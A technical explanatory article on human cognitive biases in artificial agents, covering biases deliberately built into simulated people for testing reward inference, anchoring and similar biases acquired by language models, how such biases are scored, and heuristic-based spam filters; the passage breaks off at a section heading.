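# Human irrationality in artificial agents: biases built in on purpose and biases acquired by accident

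## Two ways human biases get into artificial agents

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard of rationality in judgment or choice, such as changing an answer because of irrelevant wording. Psychologists first described these biases in people. Artificial agents are programs that choose actions or give answers. They can have these biases too, because their designers built them in on purpose or because the agents learned from people.

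*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a simulated driver that was deliberately given a bias, a short planning horizon. The driver must merge into the right-hand lane while holding a speed of 1.2 in the simulation's units. Two cars already in that lane are travelling at 0.8. At every step the program plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first one and plans again. When it plans seven steps ahead, it merges between the two cars at all four weights the researchers tried for speed. When it plans only three or five steps ahead and speed has enough weight, it leaves the road to overtake the car in front.

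The bias in the other example was accidental. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) gave decision problems to 20 large language models, the programs behind chatbots. In one problem, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who must decide how much of a budget to spend promoting a new service on social media. In one version, the model chooses from eleven options between 0% and 100%. In another, it is first asked, "Do you intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?" The 87 comes from the test software and has nothing to do with the company. Yet across many problems of this type, 19 of the 20 models shifted their answers towards the irrelevant number on average, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

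Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, a survey of research on irrational machines, distinguish between these two cases. Some agents, like the driver, have a built-in bias because their designers intentionally incorporated human irrationality. Others, like the chatbot, acquire human biases unintentionally, generally because of the data.

Researchers study built-in and accidental biases for different reasons. A built-in bias can make an agent a useful stand-in for a person. Chan and colleagues wanted to know how well a robot can work out what people want by watching them. Real people make poor test subjects for this because an experimenter cannot recruit a volunteer with exactly one irrationality, or look up what the volunteer truly wants to check the robot's answer. With a simulated person, the experimenter knows both the bias and the true goals. Other designers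 copy human shortcuts that are quick, need little information or make a machine's decisions easier to explain.

Researchers study acquired biases mostly because they worry about the effects, since people already use language models to help with decisions. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also point to Gorman and Armstrong's 2022 account of the risk that a machine that learns from human data will mistake people's irrational habits for their values and pursue those habits as goals.

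### What counts as rational

In economics and much of AI, a rational agent is one that chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the agent. To find the expected utility of an action, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Suppose an agent values money in proportion to the amount. A coin toss for $100 or nothing then has an expected utility of 50, and the agent should prefer it to a certain $40, even though the toss leaves it with nothing half the time. The definition puts no limits on what the agent values, so whether an agent is rational doesn't depend on whether its goals are good or harmful.

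To separate goals from mistakes, Chan and colleagues divide an agent into two parts. The reward function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for the agent. The driver's reward function includes penalties for straying from the target speed, for distance from the middle of a lane and for collisions. The planner is the procedure, rational or not, that turns a reward function into behaviour. A simulated person counts as irrational if the planner does worse than the best possible behaviour for at least one of the reward functions under study. By this test, the driver goes off the road because of a fault in its planner rather than a preference for doing so, since it merges normally with the same reward function and seven steps of foresight.

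No real agent can work out the best action in every situation. In the 1950s the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon proposed bounded rationality to describe what people do instead. Because their time, knowledge and mental capacity are limited, people "satisfice", meaning they take the first option that is good enough. Someone who rents the first affordable flat within half an hour of work is satisficing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described a more demanding goal for machines, bounded optimality, which an agent reaches if no other agent with the same computing resources could expect to do better.

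Under both ideas, whether an agent counts as rational depends on its resources. If a car's computer had time to look only three steps ahead, a three-step plan might be the best available, and it would be odd to call the car irrational. The simulated driver's makers shortened its horizon to imitate human short-sightedness, not because it lacked computing time.

The choice of standard matters even more for language models. Developers first train these models to predict the next piece of text, and researchers then test them for logic and consistency, as if they were people in a psychology experiment. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi call this mismatch the "GenAI Evaluation Paradox". If the people who wrote the training text were prone to anchoring, a model that reproduces anchoring is predicting well. That may explain where the error comes from, but the error can still mislead a manager who asks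 for advice on a budget.

### Are human shortcuts errors at all?

Psychologists disagree about whether people's departures from logic and probability should be called errors. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman did the defining work for the view that they should, arguing from the early 1970s that people often judge by heuristics, or mental shortcuts, that lead to predictable mistakes. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) uses new versions of one of their best-known tests. Tomasz is 34, hikes nearly every weekend with a camera and keeps a notebook of the birds he sees. How likely is it that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club? This can't be more likely than that he drives a long-haul truck, since every truck driver in a birdwatching club is a truck driver. In problems like this, many people still rate the combination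 as more likely because it fits the description better.

Gerd Gigerenzer, another psychologist, has led the other side. He and his colleagues hold that human reasoning is rational given people's limited knowledge, attention and computing power, and that simple shortcuts can work very well in the right surroundings. One of his examples is a robot that has to catch a ball. To do this by calculation, it would need the ball's speed, angle and possible paths. Professional players keep their eyes on the ball as they run, and a robot that copied them would need only the angle of its gaze.

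There is a statistical argument for this view, which Fabi and Hagendorff (2022), in *Why we need biased AI*, apply to machines. The average squared error of a prediction has three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias in the technical sense used here is consistent error, such as the error from fitting a straight line to a curve. Variance is how much the prediction would change with a different sample of data. A flexible method has little bias, but when data are scarce it also fits random variation in the sample, so its variance is high. A simpler rule that ignores most of the information can then predict better. Fabi and Hagendorff mention infectious disease forecasting, where simple heuristics have outperformed more complex methods.

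The two camps are closer than the nickname "rationality wars" suggests. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that heuristics are often effective. Fabi and Hagendorff, who largely side with Gigerenzer, accept that heuristics lead to poor decisions in many areas, for instance when people lack expertise or when their surroundings no longer resemble the ones that shaped the heuristic. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether to judge people by the rules of logic and probability or by how well they do in the situations they usually face.

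Gigerenzer's defence works best for shortcuts that make good use of scarce information, and does little to justify anchoring on a number that carries none. But it can be hard to tell whether a number is informative. A manager who hears "Do you intend to allocate more than 87%?" might reasonably take it as a hint about what the company expects. Jhang therefore gives models the same numbers twice, described once as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and once as figures from a reliable reference source. Each number is the true value either multiplied or divided by about 1.5. Moving towards the reliable source's figure can be sensible, at least for a model that does not know the answer, but moving towards the random number is a bias by any standard.

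### Other meanings of "bias"

In machine learning, "bias" also has two meanings that have little to do with human error, and Fabi and Hagendorff distinguish both from cognitive bias.

An inductive bias is any assumption that lets a learning algorithm generalise from limited data. Countless rules fit any finite set of examples, so an algorithm with no assumptions would have no basis for predicting a new case. Many classifiers, for instance, assume that neighbouring data points belong to the same group. An inductive bias can resemble a human mistake, but it doesn't have to. Fabi and Hagendorff propose turning human cognitive biases into inductive biases for learning systems that face scarce data and changing conditions.

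In debates about fairness, "bias" means unjust treatment of individuals or social groups, as when a face-recognition system makes more mistakes with women than with men. Most examples of unintended bias in Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's survey are of this kind, so their distinction covers more than cognitive biases. Unfair treatment can result from a lopsided sample of photographs, without any faulty human reasoning. But the two categories overlap, since the 30 cognitive biases that Malberg and colleagues test include stereotyping and favouritism towards one's own group.

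### How a language model picks up human habits

Developers train language models in stages, and material produced by people can enter at each one. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a large body of text, much of it written by humans. The result, called the base model, can continue a passage of text but is not yet a dependable assistant.

Post-training covers all later training, which turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. One part, instruction tuning, trains the model on examples of requests with good answers. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used two collections of such examples: Flan, a set of more than 1,000 language tasks, and Tulu-2, a set of conversations between users and assistants. In another common part, people rate the model's answers and developers train the model towards the highly rated ones.

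A bias in the finished assistant could therefore come from the original text, the example answers or the ratings. Researchers need to test the base model as well as the assistant to tell these sources apart.

### The bias score

The usual way to look for a bias in a language model is to ask the same question in two versions. The control version is neutral. The treatment version adds something that should make no difference, such as the question about 87%. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, turns the answers into a bias score with this formula:

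s = k × (mean under treatment − mean under control) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of answer options, so n − 1 is the largest possible distance between two answers. The factor k is +1 if the human bias would push answers up the scale and −1 if it would push them down. The score lies between −1 and +1.

For an anchoring question with 11 options and a high anchor, k is +1. If the model's average answer is 7.5 with the anchor and 5.0 without it, the score is (7.5 − 5.0) / 10 = 0.25, which means the anchor moved the average answer by a quarter of the scale. With a low anchor, k would be −1, and a fall from 5.0 to 2.5 would also give 0.25. The score is positive when the model moves in the same direction as people do and negative when it moves the opposite way. Kraishan found an average anchoring score of 0.16 across seven models of the GPT-5.1 generation, and every model's average was positive.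 These results rest on only five anchoring questions, though Kraishan put each version to the models ten times per setting.

A score near zero does not show that a model's answers are good, because both answers may be equally bad. The average score can also be zero when a model reacts strongly to individual questions, for example if one gives +0.5 and another −0.5. Kraishan therefore also reports the scores' absolute values.

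Scores from different studies may not be comparable either. Malberg and colleagues divide the difference between two answers by the larger answer, while Kraishan divides it by n − 1. On a seven-point scale, Malberg and colleagues' formula gives 0.5 for a move from option 1 to option 2 but only 0.14 for a move from option 6 to option 7. Kraishan's gives 0.17 for both. So we can't conclude from Malberg and colleagues' average anchoring score of 0.39 that anchoring was more than twice as strong in their 20 models as in Kraishan's.

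### Intention and technique

The bias score describes only behaviour, which can have different origins. A driving program might be short-sighted because a programmer set its horizon to three steps, or because it learned from recordings of impatient drivers. Even if we knew it had learned from recordings, we would not know whether anyone wanted the result. The company that used them might have been careless, or it might have wanted realistic traffic for a simulator.

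Whether a bias is deliberate is therefore a separate question from whether it comes from hand-written rules or human data. In their survey, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi note that programmers can write their own biases into a rule-based system without noticing, and that economists have deliberately used data from psychological experiments in learning algorithms to model how people choose.

Some human-like biases come from neither source. The survey describes 2020 work by Chen and colleagues in which an agent learned only to maximise its total reward. Under uncertainty, it came to compare the options with one another as well as calculate the value of each. Many researchers regard such comparison as irrational in people, but in very noisy conditions, combining the two worked better than calculation alone.

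| Source of the bias | Intended | Not intended |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that people write | The driver that Chan and colleagues limited to three steps of planning | A rule-based system with its authors' own biases in its rules |
| Human data | A learning algorithm that uses experimental data to model people's choices | A chatbot that shifts its budget towards 87% |
| The learning task | A learner with deliberately scarce resources, in the hope that human-like shortcuts will develop | A reward-maximising learner that comes to compare options |

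Every entry in the "Intended" column is a built-in bias if the technique used to produce it works. It may not, and Fabi and Hagendorff doubt that limiting a learner's resources would be enough by itself. The chatbot's bias is acquired, and the reward-maximising learner's bias arises from the task. The rule-based system fits none of these terms well, because its human bias was neither intended nor learned from data.

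Intention is also a matter of degree. A company that trains a model on human text in 2026 has good reason to expect the model to show some anchoring, since researchers have reported it for years. "Acquired" is still the better word for this bias, because the company does not want it. Similarly, a designer may add a shortcut only for speed and accept the mistakes it causes.

The biggest practical difference may be how much the designers know and can change. Chan and colleagues know exactly what is wrong with their driver and can fix it by changing one number from three to seven. A chatbot's developer has no such number to change, and has to find the bias by testing before trying to reduce it from outside the model. When Kraishan told models to restate every number in the question before answering, the average anchoring score fell by just 0.015, and with only five questions, that drop could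 have been chance.

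## Writing a human bias into an agent's decision rule

Designers can give the simulated driver a human bias by shortening its planning horizon. They can build many other biases into an agent by changing part of the formula it uses to choose actions.

### The Bellman equation

The formula applies to a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a task with many steps. The process has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each move. What happens next depends only on the current state and action.

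One of Chan and colleagues' tasks is a frozen lake of five by five squares. The state is the agent's square, and the actions are steps in four directions. The ice is slippery, so a step goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and to one side or the other with probability 0.2. The agent loses 10 points for falling into a hole and earns up to 4 for reaching certain squares.

An agent that considered only its next reward would have no reason to walk towards a distant prize. A rational agent needs to know the value of each state, which includes everything it can expect to earn from there on. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, defines this value:

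V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here s is the current state, a is an action and s′ is a possible next state. For each action, the agent adds the immediate reward r to the value of the next state and averages the result over the possible next states. This average is the action's value, Q(s, a). The agent takes the action with the highest Q. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With a γ of 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1.

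Since V appears on both sides of the equation, a program usually starts with a guess, such as zero for every state, and applies the equation repeatedly until the values barely change. Chan and colleagues make simulated people irrational by changing one part of the equation at a time.

### Noise and false beliefs

The most common model of human error in this field replaces the maximum. Under Boltzmann rationality, also called noisy rationality, a person chooses each action with a probability that rises with its value:

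P(a | s) ∝ e^(βQ(s, a))

The number β sets how reliably the person chooses the better action. Suppose one action has a value of 1 and another a value of 0. With a β of 1, the person takes the better action 73% of the time, and with a β of 3, 95% of the time. With a β of 0, the choice is random. When β is above 0, the best action is always the most likely, and larger mistakes are rarer than smaller ones. The model therefore describes occasional slips well, but not someone who consistently prefers a worse action.

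Changing the transition probabilities P models a person who plans perfectly but is wrong about how likely each outcome of an action is. To create an illusion of control, Chan and colleagues raise every probability to a power n and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. With an n of 2, a person on the frozen lake believes that a step goes in the intended direction 97% of the time, when the actual figure is 80%. With an n below 1, the person underestimates their control.

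To model optimism, the researchers multiply each outcome's probability by e^(ω × the outcome's value) and rescale again. If outcomes worth 1 and 0 are equally likely, a person with an ω of 1 thinks the better one has a 73% chance. A negative ω makes the person a pessimist.

### Losses and gains

Other biases concern the reward itself. In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory, which describes how people choose between risky options. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, give losses more weight than gains of the same size (loss aversion), and respond less and less to each further dollar. Chan and colleagues capture this by replacing the reward r with f(r):

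f(r) = log(1 + r) for gains

f(r) = −c × log(1 + |r|) for losses

The number c sets the strength of the loss aversion. An even chance to win 10 or lose 5 has an expected value of +2.5. With a c of 1, the person values the bet at 0.5 × log 11 − 0.5 × log 6 = +0.30 and accepts it. With a c of 2, the loss counts double, so the person values the bet at −0.59 and refuses it. The person refuses the bet when c is above about 1.34.

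The logarithm also makes people insensitive to scale, so a gain of 1,000 counts only one and a half times as much as a gain of 100. This version leaves out another part of Kahneman and Tversky's full theory, which is that people also distort probabilities.

People sometimes judge an experience by its most intense moment and neglect how long it lasted. To imitate this, Chan and colleagues also replace the sum of present and future rewards with a formula that, at its extreme, counts only the largest of them.

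### Short-sightedness

The simplest way to make an agent short-sighted is to lower γ, so that later rewards fade faster. Another is to stop the calculation after a fixed number of steps, as with the driver. But many psychologists think that human impatience has a different shape, called hyperbolic discounting. A reward of size A after a delay D is then worth

A / (1 + kD)

where k sets the degree of impatience. Take a k of 0.2 per day. Today, $100 is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 91.7, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further away, the $100 is worth 14.3 and the $110 is worth 15.3, so the person prefers to wait the extra day. When the thirtieth day arrives, the person changes their mind. This can't happen with a constant discount factor, because 30 more days of waiting reduce both payments by the same proportion.

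In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) describe a person who gets a reward of −1 for buying a gym membership, −16 for exercising, and 30 from the benefits afterwards. With a k of 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1 at the start. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is worth 0.

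The person's behavior depends on more than the discounting. A naive person buys the membership and never exercises. A sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't buy it. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A designer who wants an agent with hyperbolic discounting has to choose one of these three types.

The Bellman equation covers only one step at a time and has no term for the delay D. Chan and colleagues therefore use a different formula, which William Alexander and Joshua Brown published in 2010. It divides r + V(s′) by 1 + kV(s′). For a single reward A that is D steps away, applying the formula repeatedly gives A / (1 + kAD). The curve is still hyperbolic, but unlike in the standard version, larger rewards lose a greater share of their value over the same delay.

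### Testing an observer on simulated people

Chan and colleagues built these simulated people to test reward inference, which means working out what someone wants from what they do. It is usually called inverse reinforcement learning. The observer is also a program. It assumes some planner and searches for the reward function that would make this planner produce the observed behaviour.

Experimenters simulate the people because they need to know the true reward function to score the observer's answer. Real people's biases may affect what they say they want as well as what they do, so an experimenter who misjudged those biases could mark a wrong inference as correct.

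The observer starts with a list of possible reward functions and a probability for each. It then updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

P(reward | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward) × P(reward)

The observer's score, the log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true reward function, so lower is better. With 64 equally likely candidates, the observer scores log 64, or 4.16, before it observes any behaviour. If it then raises the probability of the right candidate to one half, the score falls to 0.69. If it lowers that probability to one in a thousand, the score rises to 6.91, which is worse than if it had ignored the behaviour.

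For the first experiment, Chan and colleagues generated 20 random environments with ten states and two actions each. Three states had unknown rewards, each with four possible sizes, which gives the 64 candidates. The observer watched 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour, and the researchers calculated the observer's probabilities exactly so that approximation error couldn't cause a poor score.

At first, the observer knew exactly which bias the person had and how strong it was. For every bias except the one based on prospect theory, there was at least one strength at which the observer did better than with a rational person. The researchers had expected rational people to be the easiest to interpret. The difference grew as the observer saw more behaviour. After 30 steps, the observer did best with optimists with an ω of 3.16, followed by people with an n of 0.1, who believe they have very little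 control, and noisy people with a β of 10.

These were the best settings for each bias, and the statistical comparison included no others. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference harder. The experiment therefore shows that some degrees of bias help an observer, but it does not show that the degrees found in real people do.

### Why mistakes can reveal more than good decisions

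Rational people who want different things often do the same thing. Chan and colleagues measure how much behaviour reveals with mutual information:

I(reward; behaviour) = H(reward) − H(reward | behaviour)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The mutual information is the average amount by which seeing the behaviour reduces uncertainty about the reward function. It is zero if people would act the same way whatever they wanted.

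Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between an option worth nothing and an option worth 1, 2 or 3, and an observer tries to infer the second option's value from those choices. A rational person always takes the second option, so the observer can't tell which value it has. A noisy person with a β of 1 takes it 73% of the time if it is worth 1, 88% if it is worth 2 and 95% if it is worth 3. With enough choices, an observer who knows β can tell these values apart. The observer needs to know β because a person with a β of 1 takes an option worth 2 as often as a person with a β of 2 takes an option worth 1.

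Even if the first option has always been better, the size of the difference matters when a robot has to act for the person under new conditions, for example if that option now carries a risk. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases a robot could choose correctly under the new conditions after watching a noisy person but not after watching a rational one.

The driver shows the same effect in a more realistic task. The observer had to find out which of four weights the driver gave to its target speed. The observer's initial uncertainty was log 4, or 1.386.

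| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Information gained | Similarity of a second method's estimate to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 | 0.350 |

The driver with seven steps of foresight merges at every weight, so the observer learns almost nothing from its behavior. When the driver has three steps of foresight, seeing whether it leaves the road gives the observer about as much information as the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds, which is 0.693 nats.

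The last column comes from a method that returns a single estimate instead of probabilities. A value of 1 would be a perfect match in direction. The researchers started this method's search at the true weights to keep it from getting stuck elsewhere, so a robot that had to start without them might do worse.

On the frozen lake, the results resembled those from the random environments. In one layout, a rational person always walks around a hole to reach a prize of 4, while a person who plans five steps ahead takes a nearer prize of 1 if there is one. An observer can therefore learn whether the small prize is worth anything only from the short-sighted person's route.

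Chan and colleagues don't explain why prospect bias was the exception. One possible reason is that their loss-averse person still plans perfectly. Transforming the rewards has the same effect as giving a rational person a different reward function, so it needn't make behaviour more varied. The logarithm also shrinks the differences between large rewards (3 and 4 become 1.39 and 1.61), which gives the person less reason to treat them differently.

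### When the observer has the wrong model

A bias is informative only if the observer knows about it. Chan and colleagues repeated the test with an observer that treated everyone as noisily rational, with a β of 10. Its inferences could be worse than those of an observer that ignored the behaviour and kept its original probabilities.

On the frozen lake, a person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to a small nearby prize because the larger one is beyond their horizon. An observer that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the person saw both prizes and that the near one is worth nearly as much as the far one. More data of the same kind would only make the observer more confident in this error.

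In many cases, the observer still did better than if it had assumed noisy rationality when it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength. It did better even when it mistook one kind of short-sightedness for another, such as a low γ for a short horizon.

We can't tell from the simulations how large these effects would be with real people. Each simulated person has one bias, whereas real people have many at once, including some that psychologists may not have discovered. The formulas are also the researchers' own translations of psychological findings. An observer that uses the same formula as the simulated person has an advantage that no robot will have with a human. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, but did not test this.

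### How accurate does the model have to be?

Skalse and Abate (2022) address this question more generally in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that assuming noisy rationality is safe for a large class of people. With unlimited data, the observer will correctly identify the best course of action as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other in every state. The short-sighted driver isn't in this class, because it usually chooses to leave the road. Assuming perfect rationality is safe only if the person is perfectly rational.

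Errors about patience are more dangerous. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), by the same two researchers, shows that if the observer assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor or slightly wrong transition probabilities, the inferred reward function can be almost unrelated to the true one. A wrong β does no harm by their measure, because it scales all the inferred rewards together and leaves the ranking of plans unchanged.

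Suppose an observer assumes that a person's discount factor, γ, is 0.99. A reward of 990 for entering a room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later would then cancel out, because 0.99 × 1,000 is 990. The observer can't tell from behaviour whether the person's reward function includes this pair, so it may infer one that does. But if the person's γ is really 0.98, the penalty counts as only 980 and each visit appears to be worth 10. A robot using the inferred function to serve this person would keep steering them into the room. The reward and penalty can be arbitrarily large, so even a tiny error in γ can create a large false reward.

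Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also prove that a tiny error in the human model can ruin the inference, but their proof requires a person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions in the data. They then rule out such cases by assuming, roughly, that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action more attractive again. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the difference between the assumed and actual behaviour, so a more accurate model lowers this upper limit.

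Hong and colleagues tested this with real people as well as simulated ones. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The experimenters decided where the pad was, so they knew the true reward. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then changed the observer's model of the player step by step from a nearly perfect pilot to this imitation. The observer's estimate of the pad's position improved as the model became more humanlike.

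Skalse and Abate object to how Hong and colleagues measure error, because two reward functions can be numerically close and still lead to opposite behaviour, for example if one gives a tiny reward for an action and the other a tiny penalty. They also point out that Hong and colleagues assume the data fit only one reward function, which is rarely true.

Much of the disagreement comes from the range of goals that each side considers. In Lunar Lander, the only unknown was one number, the position of the pad, so the task could not involve hidden rewards like those in the room. Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward function, and they accept that a narrower range could remove some of their negative results if it still included the true reward function. Hong and colleagues' guarantee is also weak for patient people. With discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, two actions and rewards of at most 1,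 their formula limits the difference in behaviour to 200, which is far too high to be useful in practice. Better models of human bias therefore seem most promising for tasks with a short and reliable list of possible goals.

Even a perfect model of the bias may not be enough to infer a person's reward function. In their work on the gym example, Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour with hyperbolic discounting usually fits several reward functions, and that the best action for someone who discounts consistently can differ between them. An observer might predict perfectly that a person will skip the gym and still not know what would be best for them if they discounted consistently. This is compatible with Chan and colleagues' results, because their observer only had to choose from a short list of reward functions.

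When several reward functions fit the data, one response is to keep them all and choose the answer that performs best if the least favourable one is true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) do this in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. The method protects against some bad outcomes, but only if the model of the person is accurate enough that the true reward function is among those kept.

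### More detailed models of human error

Recent work replaces the single β with more detailed descriptions of people's mistakes. *More Than Irrational* (2025) attributes mistakes to imperfect memory. The simulated person acts sensibly given what they remember, and the observer estimates both the memory problem and the person's current beliefs. The method assumes that the person and the observer both know how the environment works, so it doesn't cover mistakes that come from, for example, misunderstanding gravity.

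Inattention is another source of error. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses simulated demonstrators with a separate β for each feature of a task. The value is 50 or 80 for features the demonstrator pays attention to and 0 for those it ignores. A demonstrator can therefore carefully avoid one obstacle and forget another, instead of being equally reliable on both.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies a similar idea to people's ratings of language models' answers. It varies β from one rating to the next, because lowering β for every rating made in a situation that tends to cause bias would also discount the ratings that avoided it.

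All these models assume that people's habits stay the same, but people learn. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an observer that watches someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. They first assume only that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero. The observer can then predict the best option well by naming whatever the person chose last, but no method can guarantee that the observer will learn how much better one option is than another.

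If the learner is also noisy, so that their estimates approach the true rewards but their choices stay Boltzmann-rational, the observer can work out the sizes of the rewards from how often the learner picks each option. To do this, the observer needs to know β and the sum of all the rewards. As in Chan and colleagues' example of a single repeated choice, the learner's continuing mistakes provide information that perfect choices would not.

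Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a program to infer reward functions directly from behaviour, without choosing a model of human error. The program learns from many examples of behaviour paired with the reward function behind it. It came close to the maximum score on an earlier test with biased simulated people. On simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed.

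The program has to be used on the same kinds of behaviour it was trained on, and someone has to supply the true reward functions for the training examples. Researchers can get these by assigning people a goal, as in Lunar Lander. But people may make different mistakes with an assigned goal than with their own, and the true reward function for their own goals is still unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that it can't be inferred from behaviour without further assumptions.

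## Human shortcuts and limits built in for performance or safety

Chan and colleagues made simulated people irrational to test the program that observed them. Other designers give machines human shortcuts because they expect these to improve performance, or human limits because they hope these will keep the machines under control.

### Why a simple rule can beat a complex one

Gigerenzer's ball-catching rule, the gaze heuristic, can prevent errors as well as save effort. Once the ball is high in the air, the player watches it and adjusts their running speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. If the ball is at height h and horizontal distance d from the player, the tangent of this angle is h/d. As h falls to zero, h/d can stay constant only if d falls to zero too, so the player and the ball arrive at the same place. Because the player never estimates the wind, the spin or the ball's speed,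 they can't misjudge them.

Simple prediction rules have a similar advantage when they reduce variance by more than they increase squared bias. Tallying, for example, adds up the evidence with equal weights, whereas linear regression estimates each weight from past cases.

Suppose an employer predicts job performance from five independent test scores. Each score follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the true weights are 1.4, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. Factors the tests miss add noise with a variance of 4. Tallying, which gives every score a weight of 1, has a squared bias of 0.16 + 0.04 + 0 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.40. Regression has no bias, but with data on n past employees its variance is 4 × 5 / (n − 6), which is 2.00 with 16 employees, 0.40 with 56 and 0.10 with 206. Tallying therefore predicts better until the employer has data on 56 people.

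Suppose the job changes after the employer has collected data on 206 people, and the order of the weights reverses, so that the first test counts for 0.6 and the last for 1.4. The regression's extra error rises from 0.10 to 1.70, while tallying's stays at 0.40. But tallying can also fail when conditions change, because it would still count a high score on a test as a good sign if it had become a bad one.

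A shortcut sometimes gives the same answer as the full calculation. If three yes-or-no cues have weights of 4, 2 and 1, the first outweighs the other two together. Deciding by the most important cue on which two options differ therefore always leads to the same choice as adding up all the weights. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi list this kind of weighting as one of three conditions under which heuristics can be accurate.

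Simple rules have also done well on real data. Fabi and Hagendorff describe a comparison in which a rule that used only the most recent observation tracked influenza better than Google Flu Trends, which used 45 variables drawn from 50 million search queries. In 30 classification tasks from medicine, sport and economics, simple decision trees performed about as well as methods such as logistic regression.

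These studies compare simple rules with complex models. Researchers need to compare the same learning program with and without a human bias to find out whether the bias improves it. Fabi and Hagendorff found very few attempts to build learning programs with human biases.

### Two human biases in a spam filter

One of these attempts used two biases that affect how people reason with "if". Symmetry bias is the tendency to infer "if q, then p" from "if p, then q". Someone who knows that rain makes the ground wet may see wet ground and conclude that it has rained, although a sprinkler could have wet it. Mutual-exclusivity bias is the tendency to infer "if not p, then not q" from the same statement. A child who hears "If you don't clean up your room, you can't play" will probably expect to be allowed to play after cleaning it.

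Neither inference is logically valid, but many psychologists think that mutual exclusivity helps children learn words. A child who knows which animal is called a hippopotamus won't use that name for an elephant. Adults make similar assumptions. In an experiment described in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, people guessed the meaning of seven made-up instructions, such as "fep fep". Of the 29 participants, 27 gave each instruction a different meaning.

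Taniguchi, Sato and Shirakawa (2018), in *A machine learning model with human cognitive biases capable of learning*, built both biases into a naive Bayes spam filter. An ordinary filter of this type calculates how common each word is in spam and in legitimate email. It then multiplies these probabilities together for all the words in a new message, as if the words occurred independently. For each word, let

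- a be the share of spam that contains it, and b the share that doesn't
- c be the share of legitimate email that contains it, and d the share that doesn't.

The ordinary filter uses a as the word's probability in spam. The biased filter replaces it with

(a + bd/(b + d)) / (a + b + ac/(a + c) + bd/(b + d))

and makes the corresponding change for legitimate email. The formula comes from psychology. As Manome, Shinohara and colleagues (2021) report in *Self-incremental learning vector quantization with human cognitive biases*, it accounts for 91% of the variation in people's average judgments of how strongly one event causes another. Ordinary conditional probability accounts for 73%.

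Suppose "casino" appears in 30% of spam and 1% of legitimate email. In the ordinary filter, the word multiplies the odds that an email is spam by 30. In the biased one, it multiplies them by only 1.7, because the formula adds the same amount to both probabilities before comparing them.

This caution is useful when data are scarce. If a program learns from only 25 spam emails, a word may appear by chance in one of them and in no legitimate email. A literal reading of these counts would imply that every email with that word is spam. The biased formula gives the word a factor of just 1.08. Programmers often get a similar effect by adding a small constant to every word count, without reference to psychology.

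Taniguchi and colleagues trained the filters on between 48 and 1,440 emails and compared them with four other common methods. When they increased spam and legitimate email together, the biased filter did better than the ordinary one. But when they kept the number of spam emails at 25 and added legitimate ones, the biased filter caught less and less spam, which did not happen with the ordinary filter.

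A second version also used word frequency and had the best overall score for catching spam without flagging legitimate email. The researchers show the gains in graphs but do not state their size. They acknowledge that this frequency information need not come from human cognition, and suspect that human biases alone are not powerful enough to match human learning.

### The same biases in other classifiers

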